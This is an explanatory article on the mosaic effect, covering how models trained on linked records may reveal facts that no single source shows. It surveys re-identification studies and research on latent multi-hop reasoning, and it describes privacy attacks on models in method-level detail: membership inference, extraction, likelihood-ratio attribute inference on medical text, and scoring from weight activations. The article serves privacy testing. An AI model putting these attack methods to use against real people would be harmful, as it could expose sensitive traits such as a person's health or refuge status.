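# Testing whether models trained on linked records can infer facts no single source reveals

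## What is the mosaic effect, and what changes when records are inside a model?

The mosaic effect occurs when combining pieces of information reveals a sensitive fact that none of them reveals alone. Suppose a housing office keeps the names and addresses of its tenants, and a grants office keeps a list of the flats it pays for as refuges from domestic violence. Neither file alone shows which tenants have fled a violent home, but anyone who holds both can work it out. A privacy officer can check files for this risk before they are released. This becomes harder once an organisation has trained an AI model on the files, because the model might output the combined fact even if nobody has compared the two files.

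### Where the idea comes from

American judges worked out the idea in cases about government secrets. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court said that an item that looks trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone with "a broad view of the scene". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied the idea in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). In that case, 27 people and groups that had opposed the Vietnam War wanted the National Security Agency (NSA) to admit or deny having intercepted their messages abroad. A foreign government that had been in touch with several of them could compare the answers and infer which communication circuits the NSA was monitoring, even if each answer seemed harmless on its own. The judges refused to order an answer and likened intelligence gathering to "the construction of a mosaic".

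Agencies made the same argument against requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public ask for federal records. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit let the CIA withhold the size of a lawyer's fee because the figure, combined with other small leads, might expose a covert transaction. In 1982 the FBI's director, William Webster, described an in-house test called Operation Mosaic and warned that requesters could combine releases from different dates to uncover the bureau's sources. Judge Williams retold that episode in the D.C. Circuit case *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019). David E. Pozen found in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) that agencies asserted the theory more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

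The government could win these cases without piecing the information together to show what it revealed. In *Halkin*, a "reasonable danger" of exposure was enough, and the judges gave the executive's word on that danger "utmost deference".

The mosaic argument faced closer scrutiny in a case about health records. A journalist, Irwin Arieff, asked the Navy for lists of the prescription drugs it supplied to the physician who treats members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. The lists named no patients, but a district court let the Navy withhold them because a drug's name could be "the missing link" for someone who already knew fragments about a member's health, according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982). Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge, wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion reversing that decision, *Arieff v. U.S. Department of the Navy* (1983). About 600 people could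 have received any drug on the list, so even a drug with a single use would suggest only a "mere possibility" that a particular person had the condition it treats. Scalia acknowledged that a patient's visible symptoms might change the answer, and he left the Navy free to show that some part of the records did reveal a particular person's condition. Testing a model similarly requires showing that the pieces do point to a person, not only that they might.

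### Linking records

Combining files about people requires deciding which rows belong to the same person, which statisticians call record linkage. If both files carry a common number, such as a Social Security number, a computer can match on it. Otherwise it compares names, birth dates and addresses, and weighs each agreement by how much more often it occurs among true matches than among records of different people. If true matches agree on surname 90% of the time, and one person in 100 has a given surname, agreement on that surname is 90 times as likely in a true match as by chance. For a surname that one person in 100,000 has, it is 90,000 times as likely. The program multiplies these ratios across the fields, assuming the fields are independent, and treats pairs that score above some threshold as the same person. Some links are wrong, which can put one patient's diagnosis into another's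 history.

Removing names does not prevent this. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and gender. The hospital data that most states were then collecting had no names but often included the last three fields, so anyone with both files could use them to match names to hospital records. Sweeney called such a combination a quasi-identifier, a set of details that together are unique or nearly unique to one person, though none identifies anyone alone. Two genders, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years make 365,000 combinations, and Cambridge had 54,805 voters. If every voter were equally likely to have any combination, about 86% would have one that no other voter shared.

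*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from 1990 census summaries that ZIP code, gender and full birth date probably singled out 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%. The share fell to 53% when town replaced ZIP code, and to 18% when county did. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle) repeated the ZIP code estimate with 2000 census data and found a lower figure, 63%.

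To name a person they have singled out, an attacker also needs a second list with that person's name on it, and voter rolls do not cover everybody. Sweeney's team later tried the method on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had shared their DNA data without their names. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that the team named 241, or 42%, of the 579 volunteers who gave a ZIP code, birth date and gender. The project confirmed that 97% of those names were right, allowing for nicknames.

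The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets data rules for federal agencies, warned in *M-13-13* that harmless information can become personally identifiable whenever someone publishes other data that can be combined with it. OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence Based Policymaking Act* (2025) requires agencies to consider other public data "in any medium and from any source" before publishing a dataset, and to reassess the risk before each new release.

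### From a table to a model

An official with a table can do that checking directly. They can count how many rows share each combination of birth date, sex and postal code, and treat every count of one as a warning. They can also join the table to the voter list and count the matches, then reduce the birth date to a year and count again. These checks will miss outside datasets that nobody thought of or that do not exist yet, but the official can be certain what the table itself contains.

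A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into a prediction, so it has no rows to count. In training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, reads the probability the model gives each possible next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next word more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true word, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Fine-tuning continues the training of a working model on a smaller, narrower body of data. One person's record ends up as many tiny changes to weights that everyone else's records also changed.

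A data holder cannot open the model and see which joins it contains, and nobody can list in advance the questions users will ask it, the way they could list the columns of a table. The model's output also mixes stored details with general patterns. Given a patient who takes metformin, a common diabetes drug, a model will probably predict type 2 diabetes, whether or not that patient was in the training data.

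For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, consulted a panel of 12 experts. They listed ten privacy risks, including that AI may combine data about a person to infer facts that don't appear in the data. They also listed two difficulties that affect testing: sensitive data inside a model are hard to separate from the rest, and it is hard to evaluate such a model without exposing the sensitive data. GAO found that the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on AI did not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider.

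The question applies to several kinds of model. A hospital or council may fine-tune a language model on its case notes. Other models, such as the NHS's Foresight, learn from dated lists of codes for diagnoses, prescriptions, admissions or benefit claims, and predict the next code. An attacker would enter part of a person's history and read the predicted continuation. In both cases, the data holder has often already linked the records and removed the names, so an attacker has to describe the target by quasi-identifiers. General-purpose models learn from web text, where a person's name may appear in a news story, a court listing and an old forum post that nobody has linked.

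### Three attacks, and how testers score them

Take one invented tenant from the housing file, and call her Marta Lind.

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows some facts about a person uses the model to work out another. Someone who knows Marta's age, her town and the month she moved might ask the model what kind of housing she lives in.

In extraction, an attacker gets the model to output training data it has memorised. Given the opening words of a housing officer's note about Marta, the model might produce the rest of the note, including her new address.

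In membership inference, an attacker infers from the model's behaviour whether a particular record or person was in its training data. If the data came from a domestic violence service, learning that Marta's record was included reveals her connection to the service, even if the attacker never sees the record's contents.

How much an attacker can do depends on access. An attacker with query-only access can send inputs and read the output text, sometimes with its probabilities. The operator can log the queries, limit their number, filter the replies or shut down the service. Someone with the weights can compute the loss on any text, examine the model's internal activity, fine-tune the model and try as many inputs as the hardware allows, all without the operator seeing. A test through a chat window therefore provides little evidence about whether releasing the weights is safe. Releasing them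 is also hard to undo, because anyone who downloaded a copy still has it.

Most of these attacks give each person a score, and the AUC measures how well the scores separate true cases from false ones. Suppose an attack tries to identify "members", the people whose records were in the training data. It gives three members scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three outsiders 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The member has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs of a member and an outsider, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. This is the probability that the attack scores a random true case above a random false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.0. To decide who is a member, the attacker must also pick a cut-off. At 0.5, the attack correctly flags two of the three members, a true-positive rate of 67%, and wrongly flags one of the three outsiders, a false-positive rate of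 33%. At 0.8, it flags one member and no outsiders.

AUC is an average over everybody, so it can hide a serious leak. In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders, one attack might give 50 members scores above everyone else's and score the remaining people at random. Its AUC would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, barely better than chance. A second attack might give members slightly higher scores overall, with the two groups' scores forming bell curves that mostly overlap, and reach an AUC of 0.60. If each attack is allowed one false positive among the 1,000 outsiders, the first finds about 51 members and the second about three. A tester who looked only at AUC would worry about the wrong attack, so it makes sense to report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate as well.

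The false-positive rate also has to be low because attackers often search large populations for a few people. If an attacker screens a million people, of whom 1,000 are members, a test with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flags 9,990 people and correctly flags at most 1,000.

### Three routes to the same answer

None of these scores shows where a correct answer came from. Suppose someone asks the model about Marta's housing, and it correctly answers that she lives in a refuge. The model may be repeating a housing officer's note from its training data. Or it may be guessing from the records of thousands of other tenants, in which women who move at short notice with children and ask the office to keep the new address private are often escaping violence. A guess of this kind is population inference, and it would have been the same if Marta's file had never been used in training.

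The remaining possibility is that no note mentions a refuge and nothing in her file hints at one, but the model has joined her address in the housing file to the same address in the grants file. That would be the mosaic effect inside a model. The reply is identical in all three cases, so a tester needs other evidence to tell whether the model remembered a note, guessed from a pattern, or joined two files. The remedy also depends on which of these happened. If the model remembered the officer's note, the housing office could have prevented the leak by deleting the note before training. If it guessed from a pattern among other tenants, removing Marta's file would not remove the pattern. To prevent the join, someone would have had to hold back the address or the list of funded flats, each of which looks harmless to the official who reviews it.

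## When is a correct answer a leak and not a good guess?

If a model correctly names Marta's kind of housing, a tester can check whether her records contributed to the answer by asking the same question about tenants whose records the model never saw. If the model answers just as accurately for them, it is guessing from patterns. If it is much less accurate, its weights probably hold information about the tenants it trained on.

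### Attribute inference as a game

Privacy researchers describe attribute inference as a game. A tester draws a training set at random from some population and trains a model on it. The tester then picks a person and gives the attacker that person's record with one field missing, plus access to the model. The attacker wins the round by naming the missing value. After many rounds with people from the training set, the tester plays as many again with people from the same population whom the training set left out. Subtracting one success rate from the other gives the training-attributable leakage:

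leakage = success rate for people in the training data − success rate for comparable people left out

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) defined an attacker's advantage in this way in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. Earlier researchers had mostly compared the attacker with someone who had no model. Yeom and colleagues argued that this comparison does not isolate the risk to people in the training data, because a model that has learned something true about a population helps an attacker infer facts about everyone in it.

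Suppose a tester plays the game with the housing model, using 1,000 tenants from the training data and 1,000 left out. The attacker knows each tenant's age, town and month of moving, and has to name the type of housing. Without the model, always naming the most common type would be right 33% of the time. With the model, the attacker names the correct type for 62% of the training tenants. How much of that 29-point gain is leakage depends on the attacker's accuracy on the tenants left out. If it is 60%, leakage accounts for only 2 points and population inference for the other 27. If it is 35%, leakage accounts for 27 points and population inference for 2.

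A gap of 2 points is hard to interpret. With 1,000 people in each group, its standard error is also about 2 points, and the tester would need nearly 5,000 people in each group to distinguish it from zero. Like the AUC, the gap can hide a few badly exposed people. A model that had memorised the housing type of 50 of the 1,000 training tenants and guessed the rest with the usual 60% success would also score 62%.

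The people left out of training also have to be comparable to those included. If the training tenants all came from a town where nearly everyone rents the same kind of flat, and the other tenants came from elsewhere, the gap in accuracy would reflect differences between the places. Splitting the records at random before training prevents this. An organisation that has already trained on everybody has no comparison group, so it must find similar people elsewhere or train reference models on part of its data.

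Yeom and colleagues showed that leakage grows with overfitting, which is when a model performs better on its training data than on new data. Leakage also depends on how strongly the missing attribute affects the model's output. When that effect is very strong, the attacker no longer does better on people in the training data than on other people. One explanation is that the attacker can then infer the attribute from the output for anyone.

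### Recovering genes from a dosing formula

An early attack of this kind targeted formulas for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers therefore publish formulas that predict the dose from a patient's gene variants, age, height, weight, race and other medicines. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) tested whether someone who knew a patient's dose and background could use such a formula in reverse to infer the patient's gene variants.

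The attacker first lists every patient record that fits the known facts, trying each gene variant. The formula predicts a dose for each record. The attacker weights each record by how probable the patient's real dose is given that prediction, and by how common the record's values are in the population. The attacker then adds up the weights for each variant and guesses the one with the highest total, which is the most probable.

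Fredrikson and colleagues built their formula from 2,644 patients and held back another 853. Always guessing the most common variant of VKORC1 was right for 36% of patients, while the attack was right for 58%. A model built specifically to predict the gene from the same data did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, where guessing the most common variant was right 75% of the time, the attack was no more accurate.

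The formula raised an attacker's accuracy on VKORC1 by 22 points, but the attack was only about 3 points less accurate on patients the researchers had held back from training. Most of the 22 points therefore came from the real relationship between the gene and the dose, which would expose even a patient who had never taken part in the study. Across 100 different splits of the data, the attack was on average slightly more accurate for the training patients.

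The same team also built formulas with differential privacy, which limits how much one patient's record can change the result. At strict settings, the gap between training patients and others disappeared, and the attack on VKORC1 fell to about 5 points above guessing. The added noise presumably also blurred the relationship between gene and dose, which doctors need. In simulated trials, the more private formulas raised patients' risk of death or other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times the risk under ordinary fixed dosing.

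### Comparing attacks with imputation

Survey statisticians have long used imputation, which fills in missing answers by predicting them from the answers people did give. Few people regard this as an attack. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested whether attribute inference achieves more than imputation. They gave an imputer the same background records as the attacker, but no access to the model.

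The experiments used 925,128 records of Texas hospital patients and about 1.7 million US census records, with each model trained on 50,000 records. The attacks from earlier papers did badly. In three tests out of four, always guessing the most common value did at least as well as three of the attacks. For race in the census data, that rule was right 78% of the time and imputation was right 82% of the time. The best attack that used only queries reached 83%, and it included imputation.

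A missing baseline can mislead people about published statistics too. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* describes a rule that assigns every respondent the majority race of their census block. The rule did about as well as a re-identification attack that had caused alarm about the census.

Average accuracy may be the wrong measure, however, because a real attacker often wants a short list of people who very probably have some sensitive trait. Jayaraman and Evans had each attacker pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 patients in the training data, 28% of whom were Hispanic. They also tried an attack that uses the model's weights. It finds the ten neurons in the model whose activity is most strongly associated with Hispanic patients, and scores each patient by how active those neurons are. The table shows how many of the 100 picks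 were right for different numbers of background records.

| What the attacker uses | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background records only (imputation) | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Background records and queries to the model | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Background records and the model's weights | 64 | 51 | 50 |

Querying the model added little, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. Access to the weights helped a great deal when the attacker had few records, because the model compensated for the missing population data. The effect was larger in the census data, where the attacker was looking for Asian respondents, about 6% of the total. With 500 background records, 25% of the imputer's picks were right, compared with 82% for the attack that used the weights.

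That still leaves open whether the weights exposed the training patients in particular. In the Texas data, the attack on the weights confidently flagged as Hispanic about 76 patients whom imputation had rated unlikely to be, and 39 of them were. Jayaraman and Evans removed those 39 from the training data and retrained the model. On average, 23 were still exposed. The other 16 were not, but 11 patients who had not been exposed by the first model became exposed. Since retraining alone moves people in and out of the group, the 16 may not all be cases of leakage.

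In a further test, the researchers trained a model with differential privacy and attacked it through its weights. With 5,000 background records, 49% of the picks were right among training patients and 48% among patients left out, a leakage of 1 point by Yeom and colleagues' measure. Yet with only 50 background records, the same kind of attack beat imputation by 22 points. The model had revealed a lot about Texas hospital patients in general, but almost nothing extra about those it was trained on.

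### Inferring a diagnosis from a few known facts

Those models predict one value from a short table of fields. Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Fragments to Facts*, tested a similar attack on language models trained on medical text. Their attacker knows a few facts about a patient in no particular order, perhaps from social media, and has never seen any of the patient's notes. For example, the attacker might know that the patient has high blood pressure and want to find out whether the notes also mention osteoarthritis.

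The team fine-tuned several models to summarise conversations between doctors and patients, using 948 conversations. Software then pulled out the medical terms from each one, such as drugs, symptoms and diagnoses. To test a candidate term, the attacker gives the model a sentence listing the terms already known to be in the patient's summary, and reads the probability that the model assigns to the candidate as another term in it. The attacker does the same with a reference model, fine-tuned on similar conversations that do not include this patient's. The score is a ratio:

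score = probability from the target model ÷ probability from the reference model

If the target model gives "osteoarthritis" a probability of 0.6% and the reference model gives it 0.1%, the score is 6. If both give "pain" about 5%, the score is close to 1, and the attacker learns nothing. The ratio can still mislead if the target model has only learned a stronger association between two conditions. A second method, PRISM, is meant to correct for this using probabilities from general models that were not fine-tuned on the conversations. For comparison, the team also trained a classifier on examples labelled right or wrong, which a real attacker would not normally have.

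At a false-positive rate of 2%, random guessing would find 2% of the true terms. The ratio found 5.3% of them on Llama 3 8B, 9.5% on Qwen 2 7B and 2.9% on Mistral 7B. PRISM found a little over 4% on each model, and the classifier between 5.5% and 8.2%. AUCs ran from 0.59 to 0.73. The attacks worked better on larger models and after repeated passes over the data. Criminal case summaries were harder to attack, with a best AUC of 0.61.

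The ratio worked best on rare terms. Almost half of the terms appeared only once in the training data, and the ratio found 17.5% of these at the same 2% false-positive rate, with an AUC of 0.77. A flag on one of these terms multiplies the odds that the patient has the condition by 8.75 (17.5 ÷ 2). If one patient in 1,000 has the condition, a flagged patient has less than a 1% chance of having it. An attacker who already had good reason to suspect the condition would learn much more from the flag.

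It is less clear that the attack links a term to a particular patient. Rosenblatt and colleagues took their false candidates from conversations that the target model had not trained on, so a rare word from anywhere in the training data could score higher than a false candidate, whichever patient it belonged to. They also tested a model that had seen the data once, replacing three quarters of the known facts with wrong ones. PRISM's AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.65, and the ratio's stayed at 0.54. If the attack relied on recognising the patient, the wrong facts should have lowered the AUC more. The researchers attribute this result to associations the model had learned between pairs of terms. A stricter test would draw its false candidates from the rare terms of other patients in the same training data.

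The team also fine-tuned a smaller model with differential privacy. The ratio then found only 0.9% of true terms, which is worse than guessing, while PRISM and the classifier still found about 4%. PRISM and the classifier also use the general models, so some of what they found may have been ordinary medical knowledge. All three methods need the target model, so the study lacks the comparison with imputation that would show whether it was. Because each patient's terms all came from a single conversation, even a perfect score would not have shown that a model had joined separate records.

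### When the evidence is in the prompt

Many recent papers use "attribute inference" for a different task, where the attacker gives the model text the target wrote and asks what it reveals. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. In one example, a commenter complained about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

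The best result was 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. Newer models probably do better. The researchers decided the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers. Even after anonymisation software removed personal details, the models could still make inferences from local slang and other context.

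Combining harmless comments to reveal where somebody lives is a mosaic effect, but here the model combines comments supplied in the prompt. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. Leaving these Reddit users out of training would therefore have changed little. For the housing office, this means a tester who pastes Marta's case notes into the prompt measures how well the model reads them. Giving the same prompt to a model that was not trained on the housing files would show how much of the answer came from the notes.

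The two meanings are easy to mix up in a test report. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) classes attribute inference as an attack that relies mainly on reasoning from context at the time of use, and extraction as the attack that relies on memorisation. A model could do well on a test that defines attribute inference this way even if nobody had checked what its weights contain about the people in its training data.

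A person's name gives the model much less to infer from. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that shows people what a model associates with their name. In studies with 303 EU residents, GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of 50 attributes, including sex or gender (94%), sexual orientation (83%) and eye colour (74%). But names themselves contain clues. Accuracy was 50% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% among the others. The tool's prompts also helped the model by including the first two letters of each true answer among 20 random decoys.

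The researchers also tested invented names. Several models still gave confident answers, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness, which shows their defaults when they have no information about a person. A random guess at a full date of birth has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right, so when a model produces the correct date for a public figure, that date was very probably in its training data. For traits with few possible values, however, Staufer and colleagues concluded that the output alone cannot show whether the model memorized a record, combined clues or guessed from what is common in the population.

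### Is population inference a privacy violation?

Whether the housing office should worry about the 60% success rate on tenants left out of training depends on what counts as a privacy violation. The argument against worrying comes from researchers who work on differential privacy. In 2021, some of them responded to a paper criticising the US Census Bureau's new privacy protections. The critics had predicted voters' race from surnames and addresses, and found that their predictions were as accurate with the newly protected census data as with the older data. They took this as a sign that the protections might be failing.

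Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied with the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that he smokes can conclude from medical studies that he has a raised risk of cancer. But scientists established the link between smoking and cancer before he was born, so they cannot have violated his privacy by doing so. Bun and colleagues wrote that counting this as a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the related point that a test comparing an attacker's knowledge before and after a release will count everything the release teaches as a loss of privacy, including the fact that smoking causes cancer.

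The opposing argument is about harm to the person the inference describes. Jayaraman and Evans point out that somebody harmed by an inference does not care whether it came from their own record or from a pattern. They cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who held that a population inference is a privacy risk if it lets people infer more about an individual, whether or not that individual's data went into the model. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity leads to a similar conclusion. Under this theory, whether a use of information is acceptable depends on the expectations of the setting in which people shared it. Tenants tell the council why they are moving so that it can house them. A model that helps a stranger spot who is fleeing violence breaks that expectation, even for a tenant whose own file was never used.

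European data protection law also covers more than the records people hand over. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which Staufer and colleagues argue includes inferred profiles, even inaccurate ones. Participants in their studies did not regard 87% of the outputs as privacy violations, but 72% of participants wanted to be able to correct or erase what the model produced about them.

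Much of the disagreement is about whether the attacker could have learned the pattern elsewhere. Anyone can look up the link between smoking and cancer, and Jayaraman and Evans accept that releasing a model adds no risk when the attacker could infer just as much from public data. But the signs that a tenant is fleeing violence may be visible only to someone with thousands of housing files. Releasing the model would give that knowledge to a violent former partner, and Marta could not have prevented it by keeping her own file out. However, counting every correct inference as a violation would rule out most useful models, including the warfarin formula, which works only because genes affect the dose.

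Testers who accept the argument about Mr S should count only the gap in the attacker's success between people in the training data and people left out. A housing model that scores 62% on the first group and 60% on the second would nearly pass. Testers who care about harm from any source should compare the attacker's success on both groups with the best result possible without the model. The same housing model would then fail, because it raises success on people left out from 33% to 60%. These testers should also count confident wrong answers, since a false claim that somebody lives in a refuge can also do harm.

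A tester can address both views by reporting all three rates: without the model, with the model for people left out of the training data, and with the model for people in it. Comparing them also helps the housing office choose a remedy. If the model does much better on tenants in the training data than on others, the office can remove records or limit their influence on the model. If it does well on everyone, the office has to restrict who can use the model or what it outputs.

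For a fact that takes more than one source to infer, such as Marta's address matching a flat on the grants list, the model's success rate on people left out of training should be close to the rate without the model, because no single source makes the fact likely. If the model is right about 60% of those people, the tester has chosen a fact it can guess. A much higher success rate on people in the training data still doesn't prove that the model combined records. Leaving Marta out of training removes any note that mentions the refuge as well as the records the model would have had to combine, so the tester also has to vary which of her records are included.

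## Can a model join facts it learned from separate records?

Changing which of Marta's records go into training will reveal a join only if the model can make one. Suppose the housing file gives her address as Flat 3, 14 Mill Lane, and the grants file lists that flat as a refuge. If someone asks what kind of housing Marta lives in, a model trained on both files could answer "refuge" as its first word. Researchers call this latent composition, because the address that links the two facts never appears in the output. The model could also write out its reasoning, giving her address and then noting that the flat is a refuge before it answers.

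A model might even reach the answer without having seen either fact. Hundreds of small remarks in tenants' files, such as which support worker visits on Tuesdays, could together show what a building is. Drawing a conclusion from facts that were in the training data but are not in the prompt is called out-of-context reasoning. Researchers have tested it with pairs of facts and with large collections of hints.

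Some of these experiments train the model on the facts, while others put the facts in the prompt. The training experiments are closer to the housing office's problem, because an attacker who could paste both files into a prompt would already have them.

### Two invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used facts about invented people, so that no model could have seen the answers before. One training document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question asks where Russ's spouse was born. Hay is the bridge entity, which appears in both facts but not in the question. In Marta's case, the bridge is her address.

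The team wrote 693 of these chains and trained the models on all the single facts in them, so the facts were in the weights. For 450 chains, the training data also included the joined question and its answer, to give the models practice. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each reworded 30 times, and the team kept the joined questions for the test.

The four models, which included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on questions that required joining facts when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For two of the models, the team also compared the loss on the correct city with the loss on a city taken from another question and found almost no difference, so an attacker who read the probabilities, as Rosenblatt and colleagues did with medical terms, would have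 learned nothing from them.

Two changes to the experiment gave different results. In the first, the team put both facts of each chain in the same training document, and Llama 3 8B then answered some of the joined questions immediately, possibly because a model can learn to predict the city directly from the first person's name when both appear in one document. The result matters to any organisation that links records before training, because linking puts facts from separate files into one document.

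In the second, only one of the two facts was invented. The team taught Llama 3 8B facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It then asked about those things, for example who created her favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the public ones, so perfect joining would have given about 64% correct answers. It got about 20% right when it answered without writing out intermediate steps. A council that fine-tunes a general-purpose model could create the same mix of new and public facts. Marta's file might give the address of a day centre she visits, and the model might already know from the web who the centre serves.

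### Why knowing both facts is not enough

A language model produces each word by running once through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. Earlier research suggests that models store a fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. To answer the question about Marta in one pass, the model has to look up her address first and then what the flat is used for. If the layers that store the flat's use come before those that store her address, the model finds the address too late to look up the flat's use.

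The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried forcing the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the bottom layers on the first facts and only the layers above those on the second facts. The model still did no better than chance. Training it to represent the bridge entity partway through the layers did not help either.

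They suspect the problem is how the model represents the bridge entity. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an answer, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to Hay as part of a question. But the training doesn't force these two internal representations of Hay to match.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on symbolic facts and looked for where inside the model the joining of facts failed. The model again had to recall the facts from its weights. Every fact appeared on its own in the training data, but only some also appeared in examples that joined two facts. The model learned to answer new joined questions if the second fact had appeared in joined examples, even when the first had not. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed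 near chance however long training continued.

In this model, the lower layers found the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers failed at the second lookup. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. The upper layers are therefore never trained to look up facts that appear only alone. When the researchers trained them to do this, using the model's internal representations in place of words, accuracy rose substantially. Another remedy was a looped design, which runs the same layers twice so that the second lookup can use everything the first one could.

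### Exposure to joined facts

The training data can matter more than the model's size. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and details such as a birthday, birthplace and employer. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on these people's biographies, so the facts were in the weights. A model that recalled 97% of single facts could answer only about 1% of questions such as when a person's friend was born, if the people's details had appeared only in separate biographies. A model six times as large did no better.

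The team then added training sentences that joined facts about some of the people, in nine different formats. They fine-tuned the models on joined questions about three quarters of those people and tested them on the rest. With the best format, the GPT-2 model answered 76% of the joined questions correctly. For people who had never appeared in a joined sentence, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% with all nine formats, even though the model recalled 82% of the single facts about them under the best format. The models failed to answer questions that required three facts for any of the people.

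Sentences that named the friend did not help on their own. The useful ones left the name out, as the test questions did. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations specific to the people in those sentences rather than a general way of joining facts.

In that experiment, people who never appeared in joined sentences had only friends who never appeared in them either, so the model had practised neither step for them. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the second step matters more. If that holds for larger models, Marta could be exposed even if no document connects her own records. A note about an earlier tenant of Flat 3 might have taught the model to get from that flat to "refuge", and it could then do the same for her. This might also explain the Scala result, because web pages mention Scala's creator in many different contexts.

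Small changes to the training data can also make joining work. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added trivial examples in which the model has to repeat a bridge entity it is given. Several kinds of small model could then answer joined questions they had not been trained on, using facts stored in their weights. Accuracy was nearly perfect in the simplest setting and fell as the number of possible chains per person grew. The models relied partly on a direct association between the first item and the final answer. Such an association between Marta's name and a refuge would disclose her situation just as well, though someone studying reasoning might call it a false success. Lin and colleagues also note that ordinary language models already learn to copy and restate text, which may have a similar effect.

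A model can also gain this ability during training and then lose it. Many controlled experiments train a model to predict only the answer to each question, whereas real language models learn to predict every word. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the two methods on small looped models, with all facts stored in the weights. Between the two passes, these models turn the bridge entity back into the form it has as an input word. When trained only on answers, the steadiest version finished with at least 96% accuracy on questions whose bridge entities had never served as bridges in training. The same version trained on every word reached an average peak of 78% and then declined, finishing between 14% and 86% depending on the run. It could still recall both single facts throughout the decline.

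Testing one saved version of a model could therefore give a different result from testing the version the organisation releases. The study also casts some doubt on the case for looped designs, since a plain looped model never got more than 1.2% of these questions right. This may be because the training data contained few joined examples for each fact.

### Results from larger models

Newer and larger models have done much better than these experiments suggest, but mostly on public facts. Testing with public facts is tricky because the answer may have appeared alongside the subject of the question in the model's training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States,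 which a model could associate with Johansson without using the year. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reduced this problem by linking facts that have little to do with each other. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. All the models did about as well as chance on four-fact questions.

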